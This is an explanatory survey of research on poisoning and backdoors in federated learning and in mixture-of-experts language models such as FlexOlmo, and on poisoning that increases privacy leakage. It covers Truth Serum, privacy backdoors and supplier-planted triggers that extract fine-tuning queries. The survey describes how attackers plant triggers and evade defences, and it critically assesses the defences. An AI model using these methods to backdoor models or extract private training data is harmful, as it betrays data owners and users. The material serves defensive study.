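Robust rules can fail even when everyone has similar data. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), 12 of 51 participants were hostile. They used their own clean updates to estimate how much each weight normally varied, then kept their changes within that range. A bright square in the corner of a picture triggered the backdoor. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6 per cent. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean.

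| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 |

The plain mean did best because it diluted the attackers' small changes among 39 honest updates, whereas Krum could adopt a hostile update in full. But the mean fails against enlarged updates. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes in a test on handwritten digits, the attack on the mean succeeded every time.

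*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) used triggers so rare that honest participants have few or no examples that would correct the model. In one of its five tasks, the attackers labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". The image dataset for that task, CIFAR-10, contains aeroplanes but none from that airline. The attacks worked on all five tasks when 0.5 to 1 per cent of participants were hostile. Attackers who also kept their models within a fixed distance of the joint model got past every defence tested, including clipping, Krum and a small amount of noise. Those who could change only their data got past clipping, but Krum stopped them.

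Krum also excluded honest participants. When the researchers gave correctly labelled Southwest pictures to ten honest participants, Krum never selected any of their updates. The server couldn't distinguish unusual participants from hostile ones by their updates alone.

Checking the finished model instead is also difficult. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network ever differs from a given correct function is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case, though a test may still find particular backdoors.

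### Inspection and secure aggregation

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are computed from individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. The server therefore cannot reject a suspicious update or find out who sent it. But without secure aggregation, the server can recover words that people typed from their updates, as Suliman and Leith showed.

Even clipping is hard to enforce when phones clip and then mask their own updates, because the server can't check that they clipped them. A dishonest phone could skip clipping and add an enlarged update to the sum. This wouldn't weaken the privacy of honest users, whose phones still clip, but it would leave the model open to the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described.

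A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each phone could use one to prove that the size of its hidden update is within the clipping limit. The phone would have to compute a proof covering millions of weights, and the server would have to check thousands of proofs per round. The proof covers only the update's size, so it wouldn't stop attackers who stay within the limit.

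Another possibility is to compute a robust rule on encrypted updates. Adding encrypted numbers takes fairly little computation, but comparing them takes a lot, and finding a median requires comparisons. Krum is slow even on readable updates because it measures the distance between every pair. For the 6,500 phones in a large Gboard round, that is about 21 million pairs of updates, each with millions of weights. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider both Krum and the trimmed mean too computationally demanding for production systems even without encryption. Krum also has a privacy problem because its result is one participant's update.

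Trusted hardware could avoid much of this conflict. In Google's latest system, a program in protected hardware, rather than the phones, computes the updates. It can clip every update itself, and it could also compare them without showing them to anyone. An attacker who controls a phone can then only supply false data, which was much less effective than choosing the update directly in the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. However, users must trust the hardware.

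### Differential privacy against participants

DP limits each participant's influence without anyone having to identify suspicious updates. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro tested two forms of it in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022). In central DP, as with Gboard, the server adds the noise, and the privacy guarantee covers everything one participant contributes. In local DP, each participant trains with clipping and noise, and the guarantee covers single records.

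In the main test, 2,400 participants trained a model to read handwritten digits. The attacker was one of the 24 participants in every round and wanted the model to read any digit with a white pixel in the corner as a zero. The table shows approximate results as percentages.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 |
| Clipping, looser limit | 90 | 37 |
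| Clipping, stricter limit | 90 | 7 |
| Looser clipping and a little noise | 90 | 16 |
| Local DP, epsilon 7.5 | 82 | 47 |
| Local DP, epsilon 3 | 62 or 69 (the paper gives both) | 10 |
| Central DP, epsilon 8 | 83 | 38 |
| Central DP, epsilon 3 | 78 | 6 |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy (DP) stops backdoors better than clipping does, with a limited loss of accuracy. Their figures support this only for the looser clipping limit. The stricter limit stopped the attack almost as well as central DP with an epsilon of 3, and accuracy was 12 points higher.

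The results on Reddit comments, the test closest to a keyboard application, were less encouraging. About ten people took part in each round, including one attacker. Central DP with an epsilon of 1.2 was the most effective defence tested, but it only cut the success rates of three backdoors from around 80 per cent to between 39 and 50 per cent.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that clipping and noise gave only partial protection. Their attack still worked if the attacker controlled 5 per cent of the 1,000 participants in each round. Settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

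The stronger argument for DP is that it also protects privacy, which clipping alone does not. In a system with four participants, a dishonest one could tell whether a picture was in the others' training data 75 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Local DP with an epsilon of 8.6 reduced this to 55 per cent, and central DP with an epsilon of 5.8 reduced it to 52 per cent. However, local DP did not prevent property inference, which reveals a general trait of a participant's data instead of a particular record. Central DP either left that attack almost as accurate as before or ruined the model.

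#### Noise that helps the attacker

Local DP depends on participants to add the noise, and an attacker can leave it out. When only the honest participants added noise, Naseri and colleagues found that the backdoor attack worked better than with no defence. A likely reason is that the noise obscures what the honest participants have learned, while the attacker's update stays exact.

Noise added to individual updates can also hide a malicious one. Suppose honest changes to a weight have a standard deviation of 1, and each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 7. The total standard deviation is √(1 + 49), or about 7.1, so an attacker who stays within one standard deviation, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, can move the weight about seven times as far without standing out.

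Central DP avoids both problems because the server adds the noise after combining the updates, but participants then have to trust the server. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* that varying the amount of noise during training balances privacy, resistance to poisoning and accuracy better than keeping it constant.

### How many attackers are realistic

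Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on poisoned federated learning exaggerates the danger. Many attacks assume that up to 25 per cent of participants are hostile. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones.

By one estimate, attackers who break into phones and alter the updates could realistically control at most 0.01 per cent of phones, and those who only change the data at most 0.1 per cent. Such an attacker would have to buy or hack the phones, avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. An insider who controlled a tenth or more of the phones would probably control the server too, and then none of these defences would apply.

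The experiments tested attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. With plain averaging and 0.01 per cent of participants sending hostile updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on shopping records. For handwriting, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but only about two in a later section. With clipping, no attack using these realistic shares of hostile participants reduced accuracy by more than about one point, and more complicated rules did no better.

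They attribute the resilience of plain averaging to random selection, since most rounds include no attacker, but this depends on the size of the round. Their experiments had at most 50 participants per round, so if 0.01 per cent of participants were hostile, an attacker would appear about once in 200 rounds. In Gboard rounds with 6,500 phones, one would appear nearly half the time. At that scale, clipping matters more than random selection because it limits each phone to a tiny part of the average.

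These experiments did not cover backdoors. The eight Reddit users who planted one were 0.01 per cent of the participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, but the system they attacked used plain averaging with no defence. Against clipping and other defences, Wang and colleagues needed 0.5 to 1 per cent of all participants, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 5 per cent of those in a round. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. An undefended system is at risk from a realistic attacker, but an attacker needs many more phones to plant a backdoor in a system with defences that take little computation.

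Whether that is enough depends on how many phones take part. Half a per cent is five million phones out of a billion, but only about 4,000 out of the roughly 830,000 behind Gboard's model for Portugal.

A group of hospitals or banks is smaller still, and one dishonest member in a group of four makes up 25 per cent of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in such groups. They dismiss the threat of hostile updates because the members are bound by contract and run professionally maintained systems, but they did not test this judgement by experiment.

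*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes enlarged updates as highly effective but less realistic than a slow attack over several rounds. It adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually disappear as others continue training.

None of these federated experiments involved a large language model, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if several organisations fine-tuned one together. In ordinary fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one participant could easily hold that many. Averaging would dilute that participant's update, though one dishonest organisation among ten would still be 10 per cent of the participants. Later rounds might gradually remove the backdoor, but honest participants would rarely have text containing the trigger, which is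 the condition that made the attacks by Wang and colleagues so durable.

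## FlexOlmo: a separate part of the model for each data owner

In July 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities released FlexOlmo, a language model that keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part. Each owner trains its part privately and hands over that part instead of the data. Whoever runs the model can leave any owner's part out. Federated averaging blends every participant's update into the same weights, so nobody can later remove one participant's contribution.

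### Experts and routers

Most language models are a stack of layers, each with two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers usually adopt this design to save computation, and they train all the experts and the router together.

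The router holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies the entries of that vector by the token's activations and adds up the results. If x is the list of activations, rᵢ the vector of expert i and Mᵢ(x) that expert's output, the combined output is

y = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) × Mᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the experts with the highest scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights, each proportional to e raised to the score.

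Suppose x is (1, 2) and the router vectors are (1, 1) for a public expert, (0, 2) for a maths expert and (2, −1) for a news expert. The scores are 3, 4 and 0. A router that picks two experts selects the maths and public experts, with weights of about 0.7 and 0.3.

### Training without sharing data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, changed how such a model is put together:

1. A coordinator trains an ordinary model on public data. Ai2's had seven billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens of web text.
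2. Each owner downloads this public model and adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one.
3. The owner trains only the new expert and its router vector on private data (50 billion tokens in Ai2's experiment). The public expert, its router vector and the attention components stay frozen.
4. The owner sends the finished expert and vector to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator places all the experts side by side and stacks their vectors to form the router.

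Each owner trains their expert alongside the same frozen public expert, which makes the owners' experts compatible even though no two of them are trained together. In one comparison, the model averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it. Owners can also train at different times, whereas federated learning needs many synchronised rounds.

An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, and each owner's router vector starts as the average embedding of a sample of their documents. During training, this vector competes only with the public vector, but in the finished model it also competes with the other owners' vectors. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number to each owner's score, so that a private expert must outscore the public one by a margin.

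In an optional last step, each owner picks out public documents that resemble its private ones, amounting to less than 1 per cent of the size of its private data. The coordinator then tunes all the router vectors together on these documents and other public text.

### What separation costs in quality

The full FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token. It has a public expert and seven others, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. These seven datasets only simulate private ones. The news and creative writing, for instance, came from a public web crawl.

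The paper reports an average relative gain across 31 tasks of 41 per cent over the public model and 10.1 per cent over the best earlier method of merging separately trained models. Its detailed results match the 10.1 per cent figure but not the 41 per cent one. The average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for FlexOlmo, a gain of about 24 per cent. About half of that gain came from maths and coding, where the public model had scored 8.2 and 1.1.

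A smaller comparison shows how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart. It used four datasets (public text, maths, educational text and code) and 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best model trained on one private dataset (maths) | 42.5 |
| Best earlier merging method | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without joint router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted model, equal compute | 46.3 |
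| Unrestricted model, equal data | 51.5 |

The unrestricted models are mixtures of experts trained on all the data together. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo, such a model trains on only half as much data and scores slightly lower. With the same data and twice the computing power, it scores 3.7 points higher.

FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run than an ordinary model. In a further test, Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a stronger public model and compared the result with OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce its answers.

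The advantage over simpler methods may depend on how different the owners' data is. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) applied FlexOlmo's recipe to three sets of common-sense questions, where it did worse than averaging the weights of the three fine-tuned models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the recipe scored 77.5 per cent and averaging scored 80.5. But on pictures of pets and flowers and satellite images, the recipe scored 92.9 per cent and averaging scored 74.2. Averaging probably works well for the questions because the three fine-tuned models are so similar.

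### What removing an expert guarantees

To withdraw an owner's data, the coordinator deletes that owner's expert and router vector, without any retraining. If the coordinator skipped the optional tuning, no other weight depends on the data, so the remaining model is the same one the coordinator would have built without that owner. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

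The guarantee covers only what the model learned from that owner's copy. If a newspaper withdraws its archive but other websites have reprinted its articles, the public expert or another owner's expert may have learned the same text. Shi and colleagues made their datasets disjoint for the experiment. Real owners would have to search for overlaps, which is difficult when they can't show one another their data.

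Joint router tuning also weakens the guarantee. An owner uses private data to choose the public documents for this step, and those documents affect every owner's router vector. To remove all of that owner's influence, the coordinator would have to return to the untuned vectors and repeat the tuning without the owner's choices. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the last step adjusts the experts as well as the router, so more of an owner's influence remains after their expert is deleted.

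Removal also works only for a whole expert. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a record, the hospital must retrain its expert without the record or withdraw the expert. Deleting an expert from the coordinator's model does not remove it from copies that other people have already downloaded.

### What an expert reveals about its data

An owner who contributes an expert keeps the data but publishes weights trained on it. Shi and colleagues tested how much text an attacker could recover. They took 10,000 documents from the maths data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and had it generate the next 256, ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

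The attack appeared to extract 0.1 per cent of the documents from a public model that was not trained on the maths data, because some openings have a predictable continuation. It extracted 1.6 per cent from a model trained on the maths data alone and 0.7 per cent from FlexOlmo with the maths expert. To check that the attack worked, the researchers also tried it on a model they had deliberately overfitted with 100 passes through a small dataset, and it extracted 60 per cent.

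Shi and colleagues consider 0.7 per cent a likely upper limit for their datasets, since the maths data was the smallest and they trained the expert on it for three passes. An attacker who downloads FlexOlmo could probably extract more by making the router choose the maths expert for every token, judging by the rate of 1.6 per cent. For private or sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy (DP), which each owner can do without involving the others.

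Owners also have to trust whoever supplies the public model. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) showed that the supplier of an open model can plant a backdoor and later use it to extract other people's fine-tuning data.

#### Router vectors

Each owner also publishes its router vector. The owner starts with the average embedding of its private data and then trains the vector further. Jiang and colleagues object that FlexOlmo's vectors directly expose this average, which slightly overstates the problem because of the further training. But a vector that still lies near the average would show what the data is about, which a company may want to hide.

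Jiang and colleagues instead average the embeddings of N private documents and m public ones. If μ_private and μ_public are the two groups' averages, the published vector is

e = (N × μ_private + m × μ_public) / (N + m)

They argue that an attacker who doesn't know N cannot recover the private average. That is true of its exact value, but a rough guess at N gives a close estimate. Suppose one entry of the private average is 0.80 and the public one is 0.20, with 9,500 private documents and 500 public ones. The published entry is then 0.77. An attacker who knows only that N lies between 5,000 and 20,000 can work out that the private entry is between 0.78 and 0.83. Hiding the private average properly would require adding noise, as in DP.

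#### Records of the router's choices

Companies that run mixture-of-experts models may log which experts the router chooses, to balance the load or look for faults. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these records help with membership inference. They fine-tuned three open mixture-of-experts models on scientific papers, code and Wikipedia articles. Their attacker could see the model's output probabilities and the routing records, and practised on similar models fine-tuned for the purpose.

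An attacker using only the output probabilities identified between 67 and 94 per cent of the training examples at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, far more than such attacks achieve against pretraining data. Adding the routing records raised that share by between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A list of the chosen experts, without their scores, was about as useful to the attacker as the full records.

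Freezing the router didn't help. In one test the records added 9.0 points with a frozen router and 8.4 with a trained one. The router doesn't need to memorise anything, because fine-tuning changes the activations that reach it and therefore its choices. FlexOlmo may well leak in the same way, since each private expert changes the activations that later layers receive. However, Tan and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning. Adding noise to the records reduced the gain from 8.4 to 1.6 points, but the noisy records had a correlation of only 0.59 with the true figures and were much less useful to the operator.

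### Training experts with differential privacy

DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, suits a mixture of experts badly. Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, identify three reasons:

- DP-SGD clips each record's whole gradient at once. The shared parts of the model supply most of its length, so clipping also shrinks the small part that belongs to an expert.
- It divides every update by the size of the whole batch, even though an expert may have processed only a few of the records.
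- It adds the same noise to every expert, which drowns out the experts with the fewest records.

Their method alternates between training the shared parts and training the experts, with a separate clipping limit for each. Each record trains only one expert in the chosen layer, so adding noise to the updates of all the experts uses no more of the privacy budget than adding it to one. The program divides each expert's update by the number of records that expert would receive if the batch were split evenly, such as 100 for a batch of 800 and eight experts. Dividing by the true number would leak private information.

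The table shows results for Switch Transformer, a model with eight experts per layer, on the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The last column shows the share of training records an attack detected at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, where guessing would also detect 0.1 per cent.

| Training | Epsilon | Accuracy (%) | Records detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 91.2 | 3.00 |
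| DP on small added weights (LoRA) | 8 | 82.5 | 0.45 |
| DP on the same weights as RAPTOR | 8 | 84.9 | 0.50 |
| RAPTOR | 8 | 85.3 | 0.58 |
| DP on small added weights (LoRA) | 1 | 80.4 | 0.13 |
| DP on the same weights as RAPTOR | 1 | 82.9 | 0.14 |
| RAPTOR | 1 | 83.3 | 0.15 |

Most of RAPTOR's advantage on this task comes from its choice of which weights to train. Training the same weights with ordinary DP was only 0.4 points less accurate, and each figure comes from a single run. Both methods are roughly six to eight points less accurate than training without DP.

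FlexOlmo avoids some of these difficulties because an owner trains one expert and leaves the shared parts frozen. However, if the owner only trains that expert with DP, the guarantee would not cover everything they hand over. The router vector's starting value is an average over private documents, and the choice of public documents for the joint tuning also depends on private data, so both would need noise of their own.

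### A malicious owner

A dishonest FlexOlmo owner can't change anyone else's weights, whereas a dishonest participant in federated averaging can change weights that everyone uses. The FlexOlmo owner can still affect the model's answers, because their expert contributes to every token for which the router selects it, and they supply the vector that determines when it is selected.

If one expert scores 10 and another scores 4, the first gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. A coordinator could limit the length of the vectors to prevent extreme scores, or test how often the router picks each expert on ordinary text. Neither measure would catch an expert that behaves well until a trigger appears. Once the trigger appears, the expert's output passes into all later layers, and every token the model writes then influences the next. FlexOlmo therefore has no equivalent of the limit in partition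 and vote, where one corrupted part changes at most one vote.

In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that a small group of experts can carry a backdoor. They planted backdoors in three mixture-of-experts models by routing inputs with the trigger only to the experts most sensitive to it. The attacks had success rates of up to 100 per cent, and up to 94 per cent against defences that check the text or the model. But the attacker controlled the whole training process, including the router, and poisoned half of the data. A single FlexOlmo data owner has less control, so these figures don't show how often such an owner's attack would succeed.

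Deleting the malicious expert removes its backdoor completely, provided that no joint training followed the merger. The coordinator must first identify that expert. If the coordinator has an input that triggers the backdoor, they can easily do this by rerunning it with each of the seven private experts left out in turn and seeing when the bad answer disappears. Two owners working together could defeat this search by planting the same backdoor in both their experts, and the coordinator would then have to try leaving out pairs. Without a triggering input, the coordinator has no evidence of which expert is responsible.

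FlexOlmo does not protect against someone who plants poisoned web pages in the public training set. Unlike the private experts, the public expert cannot be removed. Every private expert also starts as a copy of it and may inherit a backdoor.

### Gradient routing

FlexOlmo separates data by owner, whereas *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) separates it by content within a single training run. The developer marks part of the network as removable and labels the data that this part should learn. All data passes through the network as usual, but when the program computes the gradients, it multiplies them by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it.

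Suppose a labelled example has a gradient of 0.4 for a weight in the main part and 0.3 for a weight in the removable part. With masks of 0 and 1, these become 0 and 0.3, so only the removable part learns from the example.

In their main language test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to handle the 20 per cent that mention forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch, directing what it learned from chosen words in the forest stories into those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on other stories. They also applied the method to a model with 700 million parameters.

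If a developer can label all the unwanted data, leaving it out of training is simpler. Gradient routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, it outperformed every alternative tested, including training on everything except the labelled stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption", in which unlabelled examples on a subject also tend to train the part of the network that has already started to specialise in it.

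A test on a model with 303 million parameters shows the effect. The researchers steered only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", none of which they had labelled. In a simple game, labelling 1 per cent of the data was enough to confine an unwanted goal to a module that the researchers could switch off.

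Absorption might help against poison if a developer had found some of the poisoned samples and suspected that there were more. A developer who suspected nothing would have no samples to label, so the method couldn't be applied. Absorption is also an experimental result, and deletion guarantees less here than in FlexOlmo, because the masks apply only to certain layers and words and the rest of the network can still learn something from the unwanted data.

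### A trap for backdoors

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) proposes a defence that does not need labels. The method, called Trapping and Removing, relies on a network's tendency to learn a backdoor early in training and by a simpler path than its real task. It adds a short side branch to the network as a "honeypot", an easy route for the backdoor to take. During training, it weights each sample according to entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, to steer poisoned samples towards the branch and clean ones towards the main network. The developer then removes the branch. The method needs no extra clean data and is meant for both training from scratch and fine-tuning.

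Like detectors of poisoned samples, the method relies on a difference between poison and ordinary data, in this case that the model learns backdoors more easily. An attacker who weakened and varied the trigger, as Qi and colleagues did, might slow learning enough to keep a backdoor out of the trap. Clean samples with an easy shortcut, such as the tennis balls in ImageNet, could end up in the branch by mistake, and the model would lose what it had learned from them. The plain version of Phantom Transfer, which has no trigger, would be even harder to trap.

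## Poisoning that increases privacy leakage

Poisoning can cause privacy leakage, though researchers usually study the two separately and design separate defences. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a few records to a training set can learn much more about other people's records. The attacker doesn't otherwise interfere with training and only needs to query the finished model.

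### Why mislabelled copies expose a record

Suppose an attacker has a copy of Ana's photograph and wants to know whether a developer trained a classifier on it. The attacker needs the classifier to behave differently depending on whether Ana's copy was in the training data. Adding more copies with the correct label wouldn't help, because the classifier would then recognise the photograph either way.

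Poisoning can reveal whether Ana's picture was used to train a simple classifier, one that gives a new picture the majority label of the three most similar training pictures. The attacker adds three pictures to the training data: a copy of Ana's picture with the correct label, a copy with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. The attacker then queries the classifier once with Ana's picture. If the original is in the training data, the three nearest pictures are the original and the two exact copies, and the classifier returns the correct label because two of the three have it. If the original isn't there, the three nearest are the attacker's, and the classifier returns the wrong label by two to one.

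In a neural network, the difference is one of degree. Several copies with the same wrong label teach the network that label, which makes Ana's correctly labelled picture an outlier. Training on an outlier changes predictions more than training on a typical example. For one picture of a ship, an unpoisoned network gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98 per cent, whether or not it had trained on the picture. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, the probability was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if the network had also trained on the correctly labelled picture, and at most 2.4 per cent if it had not.

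Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 250 pictures from CIFAR-10. They trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the dataset plus the mislabelled copies. They attacked each network in turn, using the others to learn how a picture's presence affects the predictions. With eight copies per picture, membership inference detected 59 per cent of the training pictures at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without poisoning. Poisoning also reduced the false alarm rate when detecting half of the training pictures from 24 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

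Poisoning increased leakage most for the pictures that had been hardest to detect. Among the hardest 5 per cent, four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent. A developer who measures leakage on clean data will therefore underestimate what an attacker could learn about ordinary records.

The same approach can reveal an unknown detail of a known record. In a dataset of people's incomes, the attack identified the gender of 1 per cent of women without poisoning and 30 per cent with 16 mislabelled records per person, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

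An attacker who supplies half of the training data can make all the records in the other half easier to detect. In a simulation of two organisations training a model together, one gave all its pictures the same label. This cut the false alarm rate for detecting half of the other's records from 24 to 3 per cent. Cryptography that hides each organisation's data during training wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses what data to contribute.

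#### Secrets in text

The attacker supplies false continuations, because text has no labels to falsify. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in which they had hidden a random six-digit number after a 125-token passage. The attacker knew the passage and ranked all million possible numbers by comparing the model's predictions with those of similar models trained without the number.

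Without poisoning, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the secret number. The poison was 64 copies of the passage that preceded the number, each followed by zeros, which made the model predict zeros and increased the influence of the real number. If the attacker could also choose the passage, for instance by designing the form that people fill in, the median fell to 230 guesses. Without that control, poisoning reduced the typical number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5.

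#### What differential privacy guarantees here

The guarantee of differential privacy (DP) holds whatever the other records are, so it still holds when some of them are poisoned. With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, an attack with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent can detect Ana's record at most 0.74 per cent of the time, however many records the attacker adds.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that differential privacy would prevent their attack, but they tested only a simpler defence that limits each example's loss. With a moderate limit, adding more mislabelled copies weakened the attack, but ordinary membership inference still worked nearly as well as before. A much stricter limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent, and poisoning could still raise the detection rate up to threefold.

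### Pretrained models that capture data

An attacker who supplies a pretrained model can increase privacy leakage without adding anything to the private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered image and text models so that their weights would store some of the examples used in later fine-tuning.

As in some gradient inversion attacks, the attacker relies on a neuron that only one example in a batch activates. The training step writes a copy of that example into the neuron's weights. Thousands of later steps would normally blur the copy, so Feng and Tramèr design the neuron so that the same step also switches it off, which preserves the copy until training ends.

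The researchers recovered dozens of examples from the weights of the fine-tuned models, including recognisable pictures and nearly perfect copies of questions. An attacker who could only query a model could still learn with certainty whether a chosen record was in the data. However, tampering lowered the models' accuracy, and a neuron that failed to switch off could ruin the fine-tuning. The researchers tested only classifiers and didn't test LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen.

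The DP guarantee held against this attack, but the leakage came close to the proven limit. Models fine-tuned with DP usually leak much less than the guarantee allows, as in the JetBrains study. A tampered model can remove this margin, as Feng and Tramèr showed by concentrating a chosen record's gradient on weights that no other record affected. They conclude that an epsilon above 8 is unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the model's supplier. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore choose an epsilon whose formal guarantee is sufficient by itself, or make sure it knows who produced the model.

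A separate study with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack that is easier to carry out but reveals less. The attacker trains a language model to memorise records that might be in the victim's data, then publishes the model. Fine-tuning reinforces the records that are in the data, and the model partly forgets the rest. In a model with 125 million parameters, the attack raised the share of personal records detected at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent from 4.9 to 87.4 per cent, or from 2.0 to 32.6 per cent with LoRA. The tampering didn't worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text, so a quality test wouldn't have exposed it. The main experiments didn't include DP.

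Wen and colleagues suggest that developers publish checksums, which are hashes of the model files. This would expose an altered copy uploaded by someone else, but not tampering by the original supplier.

### Results for larger language models

Wen and colleagues tested their attack on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attack has yet to be verified on larger ones. Two other studies have found related effects at larger scales.

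In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the supplier trains a model to repeat users' queries from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction. After a developer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it produce the developer's queries. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 private queries word for word. When the attacker also knew the queries' first words, it recovered 94.9 per cent from the largest model. The attack works because some popular fine-tuning software trains a model by default to predict the queries as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should therefore make the attack much less effective.

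In a test on mathematics problems, differential privacy nearly stopped the leak but made the model much less accurate. The average overlap between the model's output and a real query fell from 51 per cent to about 1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 14.0 per cent to between 1.2 and 4.6 per cent, even though the weakest privacy setting had an epsilon of 100. The dataset had only 5,000 examples, too few for the very large batches that private training needs.

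The attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* is closer to *Truth Serum*, because the attacker only has to add records to someone else's fine-tuning data. The attacker knows what kind of secret to look for, such as a named person's social security number, but not the number itself. About 100 poisoned records per secret make other numbers less probable, so the real one stands out. After this attack, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 98 of 100 secrets a probability above 50 per cent. Without poisoning, it gave none of them a probability above 10 per cent. But fine-tuning ran for 20 passes through the data, which encourages memorisation.

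The paper also claims that a variant of the attack gets past differential privacy, but its results don't support this. They cover only one secret number in a small GPT-2, and the correct number ranked first only when the noise was so weak that epsilon was infinite. With an epsilon of 10, the number was among the top 100 candidates, but its score was below the average for the wrong candidates.

These studies show that the effect occurs when fine-tuning models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of them poisoned the pretraining data of a large model, where a single record usually has much less influence.

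### Filters that reveal training data

Some defences leak information themselves. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines the programs that prepare a model's data and check its output.

Deduplication, which developers use partly to reduce memorisation, can reveal whether a particular picture was in the training data. Some programs delete every copy of a repeated picture. An attacker can add one mislabelled copy of the picture and then test whether the model has learned the wrong label. If it hasn't, the program probably deleted the copy, which means that the original was in the data too. On CIFAR-10, this attack detected 98 per cent of the chosen pictures at a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, while an ordinary attack detected 2.7 per cent at the same rate.

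#### How deduplication breaks a privacy proof

Suppose a developer removes near-duplicates from a dataset and then trains with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 1. An attacker adds 256 altered versions of Ana's picture, each similar enough to hers to count as a duplicate but not similar enough to the other versions. Deduplication removes the altered versions if Ana's picture is in the dataset and keeps all 256 if it isn't.

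Ana's one record has therefore changed 256 records in the data that reaches DP-SGD. The privacy proof covers a change to only one record, and the group rule gives no useful limit for 256.

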